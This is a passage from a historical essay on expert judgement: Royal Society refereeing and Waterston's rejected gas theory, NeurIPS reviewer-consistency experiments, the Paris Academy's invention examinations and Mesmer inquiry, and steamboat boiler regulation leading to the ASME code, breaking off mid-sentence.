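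Under the new system, someone who knew the subject usually read the whole paper. Referees caught mathematical errors, pointed out when a result was already known and cut a lot of padding. But they judged experiments only from the written account. When Michael Faraday was asked about a chemical claim in 1831, he replied that he "should be obliged to make experiments" before he could feel satisfied, and that he had no time for them.

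The Society did not always follow Sussex's rule either. It published 386 full papers in the *Transactions* between 1832 and 1848, but the surviving reports cover only about 230 papers, and barely half of the reports with a clear verdict recommend printing. Some reports may be lost, but Fyfe and colleagues conclude that the committee sometimes printed papers without a report, especially when it trusted the author.

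Power also remained with a few men. Fifteen men wrote half of the surviving reports from 1830 to 1848, and Airy alone wrote 27. In 1852 Thomas Henry Huxley, sure that the anatomist Richard Owen would disparage his paper on molluscs, schemed successfully to keep it away from him. When a paper had two referees, their opinions were not always independent. The first often posted the manuscript directly to the second, and in at least one case he enclosed his own critical report.

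### Waterston and the theory of gases

In December 1845 John James Waterston, a Scot who taught naval cadets in Bombay, sent the Society a paper on gases. He proposed that a gas consists of tiny, perfectly elastic particles moving in all directions. The particles exert pressure by hitting the walls of their container, and the gas is hotter when they move faster. This is the core of what physicists now call the kinetic theory of gases.

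From these assumptions Waterston worked out what happens when two gases mix. The particles collide until, on average, the mass of a particle times the square of its speed is the same for both gases:

*m₁v₁² = m₂v₂²*

Here *m* is the mass of one particle and *v²* is its average squared speed. An oxygen molecule is sixteen times as heavy as a hydrogen molecule, so in a mixture of the two the hydrogen typically moves four times as fast. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Waterston, John James* (2008), this was the first statement, limited to motion from place to place, of the equipartition theorem, which describes how energy is shared among particles.

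Waterston also made a numerical error in calculating how much more heat it takes to warm a simple gas when it is free to expand than when its volume is fixed. He got a ratio of 4/3, but his theory should have given 5/3. A careful referee could have helped him by finding the error.

Because Waterston was not a fellow, he needed one to present his work. Francis Beaufort, his former chief at the Admiralty, presented the paper to the Society on 5 March 1846. It then went to Lubbock and to Baden Powell, professor of geometry at Oxford. In a four-page report, Powell acknowledged the author's mathematical skill but thought the idea that gas pressure comes from collisions was "by no means a satisfactory basis for a mathematical theory". Lubbock, in a two-page report written two months after the reading, called the paper "nothing but nonsense, unfit even for reading before the Society".

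Lubbock may not have been sure why he had Waterston's paper. Fyfe and colleagues quote a letter in which he says that a paper has reached him "from the clouds for aught I know" and guesses that somebody wants a report. They think he meant a paper by the naturalist Charles Waterton, but they cite the letter by the archive number of Lubbock's report on Waterston, so he probably meant Waterston's.

In *Every cloud*, Bushell (2023) points out in the referees' defence that many scientists did not yet believe in atoms. The historian Stephen Brush, who wrote the dictionary's biography, thinks the referees were harsh, because by 1845 a good many scientists already accepted that heat and mechanical energy were related. Powell's doubt about the starting assumption was reasonable, but it was a weak reason to reject the paper, because every volume of the journal carried a notice that the Society did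 not answer for its authors' reasoning. Under that notice, the paper needed only to be important or unusual, or well handled, but both referees seem to have judged it by whether they believed it.

A rejected author could normally try another journal, but Waterston had posted his manuscript to England without keeping a copy. When he asked for it back in June 1846, the Society refused because it claimed ownership of every paper read at its meetings. It offered to have a copy made if he paid. Meanwhile, it printed a short abstract, which it admitted in 1892 gave "no adequate idea" of the paper's scope.

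In 1851 Waterston circulated a twelve-page outline of his theory and presented his result on mixed gases to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which printed a summary. Rudolf Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell developed essentially the same theory later in the decade and won the credit. In 1876 a correspondent told Maxwell about Waterston's earlier work, but Maxwell apparently took no interest. Waterston withdrew from scientific company and abused the learned societies whenever anyone mentioned them. In June 1883 he disappeared, and he may have drowned on his daily walk.

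Eight years later the physicist Lord Rayleigh came across a reference to the manuscript in one of Waterston's articles on sound. Rayleigh was then the Society's secretary, so he could fetch it from the archive. He had the *Transactions* print it in 1892 and wrote in an introduction that a learned society was bound to be reluctant to print work of uncertain value. He advised ambitious young authors to make their names with safer work first. Bushell calls this "mental gymnastics", and it does put much of the burden on Waterston, whom the Society had wronged.

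Rayleigh thought the rejection had set the subject back ten or fifteen years. His estimate may be too high, since Waterston published a summary of his main result in 1851 and few people noticed. But few could have judged the theory properly without the full argument, and the only copy was in the Society's library.

### How refereeing became the mark of science

For another century, many respected journals did not use referees. Independent editors wanted to publish quickly and trusted their own judgement, or asked a friend. In 1902 the chemist Henry Armstrong, a member of the Royal Society's Council, called its refereeing "an anachronism", and twenty years later a scientists' trade union complained that the referees were "anonymous and irresponsible". According to the publisher's description of her book *In Referees We Trust?*, the historian Melinda Baldwin found that readers did not consider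 journals without referees less reliable.

Baldwin (2018), in *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of "Peer Review"*, argues that the change came from a fight over public money. By the 1970s the US government was paying for a lot of research, and politicians wanted to know what they were getting for it. In 1975 Senator William Proxmire gave his first Golden Fleece award for wasteful public spending to the National Science Foundation, which had funded a study of love. That spring the House of Representatives voted to let Congress block individual grants from the foundation, though the measure never became law.

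Scientists could hardly deny that they owed taxpayers an account, but they wanted to keep control of funding decisions. According to Baldwin, they answered that expert review made science credible, and that taking those decisions away from experts would corrupt it. They increasingly called this "peer review". The idea spread from grants to science in general, and journals that had treated referees as optional came under pressure to use them.

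The scientists had an obvious interest in this argument, because it left them in charge of the money. The argument may still be right, since other scientists probably are better than members of Congress at picking good proposals. But refereeing won its reputation in a political dispute, without anyone first having to show that it could reliably tell good work from bad. It also spread for reasons other than money. Moxham and Fyfe report that David Davies, who took over the British journal *Nature* in 1973, made refereeing standard there to free the journal from accusations of cronyism.

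### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that uses referees to select papers, has twice tested how consistent its referees are by giving the same papers to two groups of them that did not consult each other.

In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided their reviewers into two committees and had both judge about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. Because both rejected most papers, they would often have agreed by chance. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rates, they would have disagreed on about 39 per cent, so the reviewers did only moderately better than chance. One committee accepted 44 papers and the other 43, but only 22 papers were on both lists, so each committee turned down about half of what the other accepted.

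The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than 9,000 submissions. Two committees judged the same 882 papers and disagreed on 23 per cent. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues estimated in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that a second run would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers. They found no sign that growth had made the process worse, but warned that accepting a smaller share of papers would make it more arbitrary.

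Disagreement alone does not show which committee was right, so Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, since they also reflect fashion and fame. Still, the finding fits the record of the Royal Society's referees, who were good at weeding out muddled and unoriginal papers but misjudged Waterston's.

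### The four questions

Oldenburg appointed himself editor. From 1752 the Council acted as the committee that selected papers, and from the 1830s the Society picked referees from its own fellows. Authors could not choose who judged their papers, but an outsider needed a fellow's help to submit one.

Oldenburg lived partly on what the journal earned. After 1752 the Society paid to publish the journal, nearly always at a loss, and referees were unpaid. Authors did not pay for a verdict, so nobody had a financial reason to please them. But the Society had a financial reason to reject papers, because long ones with many illustrations were expensive. Between 1828 and 1833 publishing took up 45 per cent of its ordinary spending. By 1894 it was explicitly asking referees whether a paper could be shorter or have fewer pictures.

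Any reader with the skill and equipment could test a published paper. Rejections were harder to check, because the ballots left no record of who had voted which way, and authors saw at most what the secretary chose to pass on from the referees' reports. Historians can assess the referees today only because the Society kept their letters.

When a published paper turned out to be wrong, the Society could point to its notice and leave the author to answer for the error. An author it had wrongly rejected had no right of appeal. Referees dismissed Waterston's paper, and it was printed 46 years later because a new secretary happened to read a footnote to his work on sound.

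## The Paris Academy of Sciences as the state's examiner

The Royal Society declined to give opinions as a body, but the Academy of Sciences in Paris gave them as part of its duties to the king. Louis XIV's minister Colbert founded the Academy in 1666, and the crown paid its members. Under royal rules of 1699, the Academy had to examine machines for which people wanted a royal privilege, whenever the king ordered it, and certify whether they were new and useful.

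### Examining machines

A privilege usually gave an inventor the sole right to exploit an invention for some years. *Examining inventions, shaping property* (Baudry, 2019) describes how inventors obtained one in the eighteenth century. The Bureau du Commerce, which advised the royal council on economic matters, examined the invention first. Its examiners, who included academicians and sometimes craftsmen, watched the machine run or tested the chemical process, because inventors often exaggerated. They mainly wanted to know whether the invention was useful. If the king granted the privilege, a high court such as the Parlement of Paris still had to register it, and the Parlement asked the Academy whether the invention was new as well as useful. *Commentary on the Déclaration royale on privileges granted to inventors* (Rideau, 2008) identifies the same two criteria in the law of 1762.

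For each case the Academy named a few members as commissioners, who inspected the machine and reported to their colleagues. In 1726 two Englishmen sought a privilege for a steam engine they had set up at Passy, just outside Paris. Thomas Newcomen had designed this type of engine to pump water out of mines. Delaunay (2018), in *Newcomen à l'académie*, found that the Academy worked closely with royal officials on the request, from the first examination to the final grant. The Academy also had to consider a rival, Boffrand, who said he had finished two engines a year before the Englishmen built theirs.

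To judge novelty, the Academy needed records of earlier inventions. It kept a collection of machines and published seven volumes describing those it had approved, *Machines et inventions approuvées par l'Académie Royale des Sciences* (1735–1777). In 1752 the king gave the builder Louis Petit and his associate Nicolas Prévost a privilege for a machine that sawed stone and marble. The academicians found an identical machine in their collection and in print, so in their view the Parlement could not register the privilege.

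The Academy's approval gave an inventor no legal rights. But its members advised at both stages, so inventors often went to the Academy first, hoping that an early endorsement would help them later. For the same reason, an unfavourable report could do an inventor a lot of damage.

### Mesmer's invisible fluid

The Academy's best-known inquiry was into a medical treatment. Franz Mesmer, a physician who had left Vienna with a damaged reputation, arrived in Paris in 1778. He taught that an invisible fluid filled the universe and flowed through the body, that disturbances in its flow caused every disease, and that he could correct them. He called this animal magnetism.

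Patients sat around a covered oak tub with iron rods sticking out of its lid, and pressed the rods against the parts of their bodies that hurt while someone played the piano. The magnetiser stared at them, pointed a rod or a finger, and pressed on their abdomens, sometimes for hours. Some patients felt nothing, while others had convulsions that could last over three hours. The magnetisers called these convulsions "crises" and believed that they healed the patient.

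In 1780 Mesmer offered the Paris Faculty of Medicine a trial. Donaldson (2014) translates his proposal and the later official reports in *The Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism*. Mesmer wanted to divide twenty-four patients into two groups by lot. He would treat one group, the Faculty's doctors would treat the other, and government observers with no ties to medicine would sign the records. The design resembled a modern clinical trial, but Mesmer would not reveal his method. The Faculty rejected the offer without discussing its merits and threatened to expel Charles Deslon, the member who had presented it.

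In March 1784 Louis XVI appointed four of the Faculty's doctors to investigate. At their request he added five academicians: the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, the astronomer Jean-Sylvain Bailly, Benjamin Franklin, Jean-Baptiste Le Roy and Gabriel de Bory. According to the James Lind Library, Mesmer refused any test of whether animal magnetism existed. Deslon, who by then had his own practice, agreed to cooperate, so the commissioners studied him instead.

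Deslon wanted the commissioners to judge him by his cures. They refused, because many sick people recover without treatment. They described a young woman whose two breast lumps disappeared after a violent coughing fit at the opera. They wrote that if she had been taking a medicine recommended by a surgeon, its maker would have received the credit.

Mesmer's comparison group would have answered much of this objection, because patients in both groups would sometimes have recovered on their own. But twelve patients on each side, with almost any mixture of diseases, would have been too few to show much. Even if Mesmer's patients had done clearly better, that would not have shown that a fluid was responsible, since they also got music, touch and hope. The commissioners decided to test first whether the fluid existed by looking for its immediate effects on the body.

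### Separating the fluid from the imagination

An electrometer and an iron needle showed no electricity or ordinary magnetism in the tub. The commissioners then sat around a tub themselves every week, for up to two and a half hours at a time, and once on three days running. They felt nothing they could attribute to magnetism. Five of the fourteen sick people they tested seemed to respond. Three of the five were poor patients whom the commissioners had paid to take part, and who might have thought a reaction would please them.

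Lavoisier saw that the commissioners had to magnetise people without their knowledge, to test whether the fluid did anything by itself. They also had to persuade people that they were being magnetised when they were not, to test whether belief alone could produce the effects.

The commissioners started with a doctor called Jumelin, who had his own method of magnetising. He ignored the body's "poles", which Mesmer and Deslon thought essential, but got the same results, so the commissioners concluded that the poles were imaginary. One woman felt heat wherever he pointed his hand. When the commissioners covered her eyes, she felt it in the wrong places and kept feeling it when he did nothing. For later trials they made a blindfold from two rubber cups stuffed with eiderdown, which shut out all light. A man with medical knowledge put it on and reported heat like a stove's in his lower back, though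 nobody had magnetised him.

None of these people had convulsions, so the commissioners still had to find out whether belief could cause a full crisis. Magnetisers claimed that a sensitive person who stood under a magnetised tree would feel its effects and might faint. Deslon agreed to a test in Franklin's garden at Passy. The commissioners wanted him to choose the subject, so that nobody could blame a failure on an insensitive subject. He brought a boy of about twelve who had reacted to magnetism before.

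While the boy waited indoors with a minder, Deslon magnetised an apricot tree that stood well apart from the others. The commissioners then blindfolded the boy, led him to four different trees, and had him hug each for two minutes. Deslon said the trial might fail unless he pointed his cane at the apricot tree, so the commissioners kept Deslon at a distance and stood between him and the boy to block any signal.

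At the first tree, twenty-seven feet from the apricot, the boy sweated, coughed and complained of a headache. He felt dazed at the second. At the third he felt worse and said he believed he was getting close, though he was about thirty-eight feet away. At the fourth, forty-eight feet away, he passed out and his limbs went stiff. The others carried him to a lawn, where Deslon revived him.

Because the boy collapsed, Deslon could not blame the result on a lack of sensitivity that day. The collapse happened at the tree farthest from the magnetised apricot tree. Deslon suggested that all trees are naturally magnetic and that his presence had strengthened their magnetism. The commissioners replied that sensitive people would then risk convulsions whenever they entered a garden, and that the boy had sat opposite Deslon in the coach without trouble. But the boy never reached the apricot tree, so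 the trial did not show that a magnetised tree had no effect.

On another day Deslon brought two women to Passy. While he was with Franklin in a different room, the commissioners blindfolded one of them and pretended he had come in. She began to shiver after three minutes and soon had a crisis. They sat the other, whom the report calls Mademoiselle B, in front of a closed door and told her Deslon was magnetising her from behind it. Within three minutes she was in convulsions and bit her hand hard enough to leave tooth marks. Nobody had touched either woman, even to take a pulse, so Deslon could not say the fluid had passed by contact.

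The first woman later went to Lavoisier's, where the commissioners handed her ordinary porcelain cups one after another. She had a crisis at the fourth. Then Deslon gave her a drink in a cup he had magnetised, and she drank it calmly and said she felt much better.

The commissioners still had to show what magnetism did to someone who didn't know she was being magnetised. They invited Mademoiselle B, a linen worker, to a house on the pretext of giving her sewing. They had replaced the door between two rooms with a paper screen, which Deslon said the fluid could pass through, and had put the only free chair in front of it. A doctor on the commission magnetised her from the other side for half an hour, from a foot and a half away, following all of Deslon's rules. She chatted cheerfully and said she was well.

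The doctor then went round to her side and, with her permission, magnetised her in plain view from the same distance. This time he deliberately reversed the poles, which in theory should have prevented any effect. She felt ill within three minutes and had been through a complete crisis by twelve, so she had been able to react that day. When the doctor told her it was time to stop and held up two crossed fingers, she recovered in another three minutes.

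Several people had a crisis when nobody had magnetised them, which is strong evidence that belief alone could cause one. The evidence that magnetism did nothing without belief is weaker, because the best trial of it involved only one woman. The commissioners who questioned the subjects also knew who was really being magnetised, and they deliberately asked leading questions. That was a good way to find out how far suggestion could go, but a modern trial would keep this information from the questioner as well as the subject.

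### Publication and the believers' replies

The commissioners signed their report on 11 August 1784, and the king had it printed. Bailly told the Academy that a good government had an interest in destroying an error that kept sick people from seeking other help. The commissioners also warned in the report that repeated crises could become a habit, spread through towns and even affect later generations, but they had not tested any of this.

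The commissioners also wrote a secret report for the king. The magnetisers were always men, and most of the patients in crisis were women. The commissioners thought that many of the convulsions were sexual, and Deslon had admitted to the head of the Paris police that a man could easily abuse a woman in that state. Donaldson considers the report a shrewd attempt to protect vulnerable women, but because it was secret, the women who most needed the warning could not read it.

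Mesmer protested that the commissioners had examined Deslon's magnetism and not his. They had expected this and argued in a note to their report that Deslon's principles matched the twenty-seven propositions Mesmer had published in 1779, that the two men had treated patients side by side, and that their patients had the same crises. Deslon may have represented the system badly, as a nineteenth-century review of Mesmer's *Memoir on the Discovery of Animal Magnetism* still claimed, but Mesmer could have taken his place at any time.

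The botanist Antoine-Laurent de Jussieu, who had served on a parallel commission for the Royal Society of Medicine, dissented. He agreed that nobody had demonstrated a universal fluid, but he thought that one person could produce a real effect on another by touch, and occasionally just by coming near. He attributed this to body heat.

Deslon conceded much of the argument in June, when he told the commissioners at Franklin's house that imagination had the largest part in his results. He added that if imagination could relieve suffering, doctors ought to use it. Many other believers conceded nothing. A scornful nineteenth-century review of *An Introduction to the Study of Animal Magnetism* says that mesmerist "Societies of Harmony" sprang up everywhere after the verdict and attracted crowds of wealthy people. Those who felt better after a session may not have cared whether a fluid was the reason.

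### The stone from Lucé

The commissioners had relied on a rule that nobody should accept a new cause while a known one could explain the facts. Lavoisier had followed much the same rule twelve years earlier, and it had led him to the wrong answer.

In 1769 the abbé Bachelay sent the Academy a piece of a stone that people had reportedly seen fall from the sky at Lucé, in the province of Maine. Westrum (1978), in *A Missed Connection*, notes that the Academy received three such "thunderstones" that year from independent sources, and that its historian remarked on how alike they were. Lavoisier, Fougeroux de Bondaroy and Cadet analysed one and reported in 1772 that it had not fallen from the sky. They thought it was an ordinary rock containing iron and sulphur, perhaps struck by lightning, and added that true physicists had always doubted that such stones existed.

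The commissioners' scepticism was understandable, because nobody knew of anywhere in the sky that a stone could come from. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* observes that peasants supplied most of the reports and that scholars often discounted them for that reason. But the academicians had three similar stones from distant places, a clue that did not depend on anyone's word. Analysing one stone could show what it was made of, but they needed to compare all three with one another and with the local rock to learn whether the stones had a common origin.

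In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni argued in a book that stones did fall from the sky and that they came from space. He had trained as a lawyer, and he compared eyewitness reports from different countries and centuries much as a court compares testimony. He found that they agreed too well for coincidence. He also connected the stones with fireballs, which witnesses had seen moving too fast to have formed in the air. Many readers found the idea absurd.

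The chemist Edward Howard then analysed stones that had reportedly fallen in different countries and found that they resembled one another and contained nickel. According to the website Cosmovisions, he concluded in an 1802 paper to the Royal Society that stones did fall, even if this could not be explained.

On 26 April 1803, about three thousand stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy. Villagers sold them to collectors, and specimens soon reached Paris. Cambridge University Press' *Jean Baptiste Biot founder of the scientific study of meteorites* (2021) says that the interior minister sent the young physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. He first examined local minerals and man-made objects to see whether the stones might have come from the area. Then he took statements from coachmen, travellers, clergymen and professional people. The American Astronomical Society (2018) adds that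 he considered each witness's credibility and possible biases, and mapped where the stones had landed.

Biot found stones that looked like one another and like those from earlier falls, but unlike the local rock. People might have exaggerated a thunderstorm, but they could not have scattered thousands of matching stones across the countryside. Witnesses of different ranks, who had little reason to tell the same lie, also described the same event. Each kind of evidence made up for a weakness in the other, because chemistry could not show that the stones had fallen and testimony alone had failed to persuade the Academy.

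The evidence in Biot's report settled that stones fell from the sky, but scientists went on arguing about where the stones came from, and some suggested volcanoes on the Moon. The American Astronomical Society therefore gives the report a little too much credit when it says the report won acceptance for the extraterrestrial origin of meteorites.

In 1784 the commissioners investigating mesmerism could produce a crisis whenever they liked and change one condition at a time. The academicians who examined a stone said to have fallen from the sky in their 1772 report could not repeat the fall, so they had to decide how much to believe witnesses they had not met. They treated a lack of good evidence for the fall as evidence that it had not happened.

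### How the Academy lost its powers

During the French Revolution, the Academy lost its power over inventions before it was abolished. Demeulenaere-Douyère's *Défendre les intérêts moraux et économiques des inventeurs* describes a society of craftsmen and inventors, formed in 1790 and 1791, that largely inspired new patent laws and got the National Assembly to pass them. Under the law of 1791, inventions were no longer examined before being patented, and an inventor only had to file a description and pay a fee, from 300 livres for a five-year patent to 1,500 for a fifteen-year one.

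The academician Dionis du Séjour wanted to keep examination. Stanislas de Boufflers, who presented the law, replied that a patent protected a natural right, which no panel of experts should be able to refuse. He argued that an invention's worth would become clear only in use, so the public should judge it by choosing whether to buy it. The fee would discourage people from patenting things that did not work.

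On 8 August 1793 the Convention, the revolutionary parliament, abolished all the royal academies. The historian Roger Hahn, in *The Anatomy of a Scientific Institution* (1971), linked this to the Revolution's wider attack on privileged corporations and to craftsmen's resentment at having academicians rule on their work. Jean-Paul Marat, a physician turned radical journalist, had sought the Academy's approval around 1780 for his experiments on light, which contradicted Newton, but the Academy had declined to endorse them. In 1791 he published a pamphlet attacking its members as modern charlatans.

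Marat was assassinated almost four weeks before the Convention voted to suppress the Academy of Sciences, which weakens the case for blaming him. The Convention also closed the academies of literature and painting, which had never rejected an inventor's machine. General hostility to privilege therefore probably explains the suppression better than inventors' complaints do. Those complaints explain why the Academy of Sciences had already lost its examining role in 1791.

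The Academy returned in 1795 as part of the new Institute of France, with less power. When an inventor called Martinet wrote to it in 1797 about his large carriages, as if nothing had changed, it declined to examine them. But Baudry found that examination had quietly resumed in 1796, when the interior ministry began sending patent applications to a committee whose members later included the physicist André-Marie Ampère and the chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac. Officially the committee checked only whether the descriptions were clear enough, but it also commented on whether the inventions were new and useful. At first it kept these comments from the applicants.

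The state had abolished expert examination on principle but then found it hard to do without. The committee could advise against a patent but not refuse one. Of the patents the state issued between 1796 and 1839, 22 per cent had received a negative opinion. From 1828 to 1839, about a fifth of applicants withdrew after the committee examined their requests, though some may have had other reasons. Applicants made familiar complaints about the new examiners, and in 1820 one accused them of trying to steal his invention.

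### The four questions

The king controlled who sat in the Academy, and the Academy named the commissioners who examined each machine. The king himself chose the commissioners for the Mesmer inquiry. Neither the inventors nor Deslon had any say in who judged them, but Deslon picked several of the people on whom the commissioners tested his claims.

The crown paid the academicians, so they did not depend on fees from inventors. The doctors on the Mesmer commission had a clearer conflict of interest. If Mesmer was right, their training was worthless, and their Faculty had already threatened Deslon for supporting him. The academicians had less at stake, so the doctors were wise to ask for them to join the commission.

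Other people could check much of this work. The Academy published descriptions of the machines it had approved, and anyone with a blindfold and a willing subject could repeat the Mesmer trials. Even before the report came out, a doctor named Sigault told one of the commissioners that he had made a woman faint by pretending to know Mesmer's methods. Others could also have examined the stones from 1769, but for decades hardly anyone thought it worth the trouble.

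The Academy had no procedure for reopening a case. Its verdict on the Lucé stone stood for thirty-one years, until the son of a German lawyer, an English chemist and finally an investigator from the Academy's successor had assembled the evidence against it. Lavoisier never learned of his mistake, because the revolutionary government guillotined him in May 1794 as a former tax collector.

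## Steam boilers: how an engineers' safety code became law and was then abused

In 1824 members of the US House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats. An eighteenth-century French minister could have sent such a question to the Academy, but Congress had no experts to ask. According to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology, members had almost no information about steam engines and little time left in the session, so the proposal lapsed. That year, craftsmen and inventors in Philadelphia founded the Franklin Institute "for the promotion of the mechanic arts".

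High-pressure engines were light and cheap and suited the Mississippi and Ohio rivers, but their boilers sometimes burst. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) quotes a captain who saw the steamboat *Knoxville* blow up at a New Orleans wharf in December 1850. One of its boilers passed through the cabin of a neighbouring boat and landed in the ladies' cabin of another. The *Knoxville*'s iron safe flew over two boats and hit a third.

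### What made boilers burst

People who worked with boilers disagreed about why the boilers exploded. The simplest explanation was that pressure had built up until the metal gave way. Many engineers doubted this because they thought a slow rise in pressure would only tear a seam and let the steam out, so they looked for a more sudden cause.

Several theories began with a fall in the water level, which let the fire heat bare metal until it glowed. Jacob Perkins, an American engineer working in London, thought the steam above the water then became extremely hot, and that any water splashing up into it would turn to steam all at once. Others believed that the red-hot iron split water into its elements and that the hydrogen exploded. Some blamed electricity, an idea that a trade magazine was still attacking in 1872, according to *Boiler Explosions*, an online collection of old articles.

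In 1830 the Franklin Institute formed a committee to investigate boiler explosions, and the committee began by asking for evidence. The Institute's *Explosions of Steam Boilers* prints letters from people in New York, Rhode Island and Pennsylvania, and three from one man in New Albany, Indiana, on the Ohio River. But witnesses usually saw only the wreckage, and the engineer who knew how much water the boiler had held was often dead.

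The Treasury Department then agreed to pay for apparatus, and the committee members worked unpaid. Alexander Dallas Bache, a young professor of natural philosophy and a great-grandson of Benjamin Franklin, led the work. The committee built a small iron boiler with glass windows in its ends so members could watch the water while they changed one condition at a time.

To test Perkins's theory, they sprayed water into very hot steam. The pressure fell because the water cooled the steam. When they let water fall on the red-hot bottom of the boiler, the pressure rose fast. Low water was therefore dangerous, but not for the reason Perkins gave. They also collected the gas that formed over hot iron and found no hydrogen that would burn.

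The committee also filled iron and copper cylinders with water, lit fires under them and let the pressure climb slowly until the cylinders exploded violently. A boiler could therefore blow up because the pressure exceeded what the metal could bear, without any mysterious sudden force.

Other trials exposed faults in the safety equipment. Engineers judged the water level by opening small taps on the side of the boiler, but opening a tap made the water foam, so a boiler that was nearly empty could look full. Some boilers had alloy plugs that were supposed to melt and release the steam when the boiler's metal overheated. Under pressure, the parts of the alloy that melted first oozed out and left a plug that melted only at a higher temperature.

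The Franklin Institute published its first report of these experiments in 1836, and a companion report gave the strength of boiler iron at different temperatures. The committee used a small boiler in Philadelphia, so it could find out which causes were possible but not how often each had destroyed a boat. But anyone could build a similar boiler and repeat the trials, and the committee did not sell boilers. It also drafted a law for Congress.

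### Two steamboat laws

Congress passed a much weaker law in 1838. Under it, a federal judge appointed inspectors, and the owner of a boat paid one of them five dollars every six months to examine its boilers. Congress did not say what the inspector had to test or what counted as a pass. It told owners to employ "experienced and skilful engineers" but did not say who would decide which engineers qualified. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence, and a captain or engineer whose negligence had killed people could go to prison for manslaughter.

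The law of 1852 settled many of these points. Inspectors had to test each boiler of a passenger steamer with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which the law capped at 110 pounds per square inch. Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which the inspectors granted after an examination and could revoke. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who met every year to agree on rules.

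Nobody kept reliable records of the deaths before 1852. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions since 1816 had killed 2,563 people and injured 2,097. He calculated these totals by taking the averages from explosions with known casualties, eleven deaths and nine injuries, and multiplying them by the total number of explosions.

The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that the explosions had taught Americans to accept federal regulation and that the 1852 law had worked. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1995) tested this in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, using new figures for explosions, deaths and traffic. They found that the 1852 law cut explosions sharply at first. But boilers had been getting safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, and the number of disasters had stayed high because far more people were travelling. A later version of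 the paper adds that the 1838 law had no such effect. The study suggests that federal research, including work like the Franklin Institute's, may have saved more lives than federal inspection.

That conclusion is plausible but hard to prove, because better knowledge spreads gradually, so there is no particular date at which to look for a drop. The drop after 1852 is also hard to interpret, because Congress acted after several terrible years, and a return to average would have looked like an improvement even without a law. The contrast with 1838 still favours the later law, since Congress had also acted in response to disasters that year.

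Inspection also left large gaps. In April 1865 inspectors at St Louis certified the steamboat *Sultana*. Less than two weeks later, a mechanic hastily patched one of its boilers, and the captain took on more than 2,000 people, mostly freed Union prisoners, though the boat's legal limit was 376. The boilers exploded near Memphis and more than 1,100 people died.

### The Treasury's favourite device

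The new inspection service made a serious mistake in the 1850s, when the Treasury pressed steamboat owners to install the Evans Patent Safety Guard. Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, had perfected the device in 1850. An alloy inside it was meant to melt when the boiler overheated, setting off a warning. Bache had published a similar design in 1836.

The captain who saw the *Knoxville* explode was sure that the guard would have saved it. He wrote that a boy had offered the boat's engineer a pamphlet by Evans on the day of the explosion, and the engineer had replied that he understood his business. Treasury officials held a similar view to the captain's and wanted a machine that would protect passengers from careless engineers. By 1855 hundreds of boats carried the guard.

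The engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and "humbug". According to Bernhardt, they resented losing control of their machinery, but the guard also apparently did not work well. The Treasury asked the chemist James Booth to produce a reliable alloy, and he was still making it in 1858. The engineers revolted openly in 1859, which ended the guard's use by the early 1860s.

Evans's family profited from the guard, and the engineers did not want an automatic device to report their mistakes. But the engineers, who used it every day, were right about its performance, and the Treasury took years to accept this. The Franklin Institute's experiments had shown how unreliable such alloys could be, but Bache's reputation and Evans's scientific language helped persuade officials that this one was different.

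### Insurers who inspect

The steamboat laws did not cover factories, where boilers also exploded. British engineers had begun to offer factory owners insurance with regular inspections. Edward Bindon Marten, chief engineer at one such insurer, published *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), which contains brief accounts he had gathered for the company of explosions from 1866 to 1871.

A group of men in Hartford, Connecticut, brought the idea to the United States. Their Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company received its charter in 1866, a year after the *Sultana* disaster. Its inspectors examined each boiler before the company insured it and at intervals afterward. The owner had to repair any dangerous fault they found or lose the insurance. The company had to pay if a boiler exploded because of a fault its inspectors had missed.

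A steamboat inspector usually lost nothing by passing a bad boiler, but an insurer lost money if it passed one or if it was so strict that customers left. The company therefore had a reason to find out which faults led to explosions, and it could do so from its inspection and claims records. Engineering manuals borrowed its material. Fire insurers later applied the same logic to electrical and building products.

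But an insurer needs to be right about risk only on average. It can set its premiums to cover the occasional disaster and still make a profit, even if people near the boiler are killed. Its policy also covered mainly the owner's losses, so the insurer did not pay for all the harm a death caused. And a factory owner who thought inspection was a waste of money could go without insurance.

### From Brockton to a national code

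On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. The boiler shot up through the building, the floors collapsed and the wreckage caught fire.

The boiler had a lap seam, in which the edge of one iron or steel plate overlaps the next and rivets hold them together. The overlap keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so the plate bends slightly beside the rivets each time the pressure rises. After years of bending, a crack can form where the overlap hides it from an inspector. John Bowditch, a curator at the Henry Ford Museum, explains that the modern code bars lap-seam boilers more than twenty years old from high-pressure service because these cracks develop slowly.

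In 1907 Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules. Its five members were a state inspector and representatives of boiler users, boiler makers, insurers and the engineers who ran the boilers. The board wrote detailed rules for building boilers, and Ohio adopted its own in 1911. Manufacturers might now have to design a different boiler for every state.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a professional society founded in 1880. In 1911 its president, Edward Meier, appointed a committee to write a boiler standard that every state could use. Meier ran a boiler company, so he had a commercial as well as a public interest in uniform rules. The society published the first edition of its boiler code in 1914.

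A central rule in the code tells a designer how much pressure a cylindrical boiler may carry. Steam pushes outward on the shell and tries to split it lengthwise. The wider the shell, the greater the force, and the thicker the plate, the better it resists. The rule is

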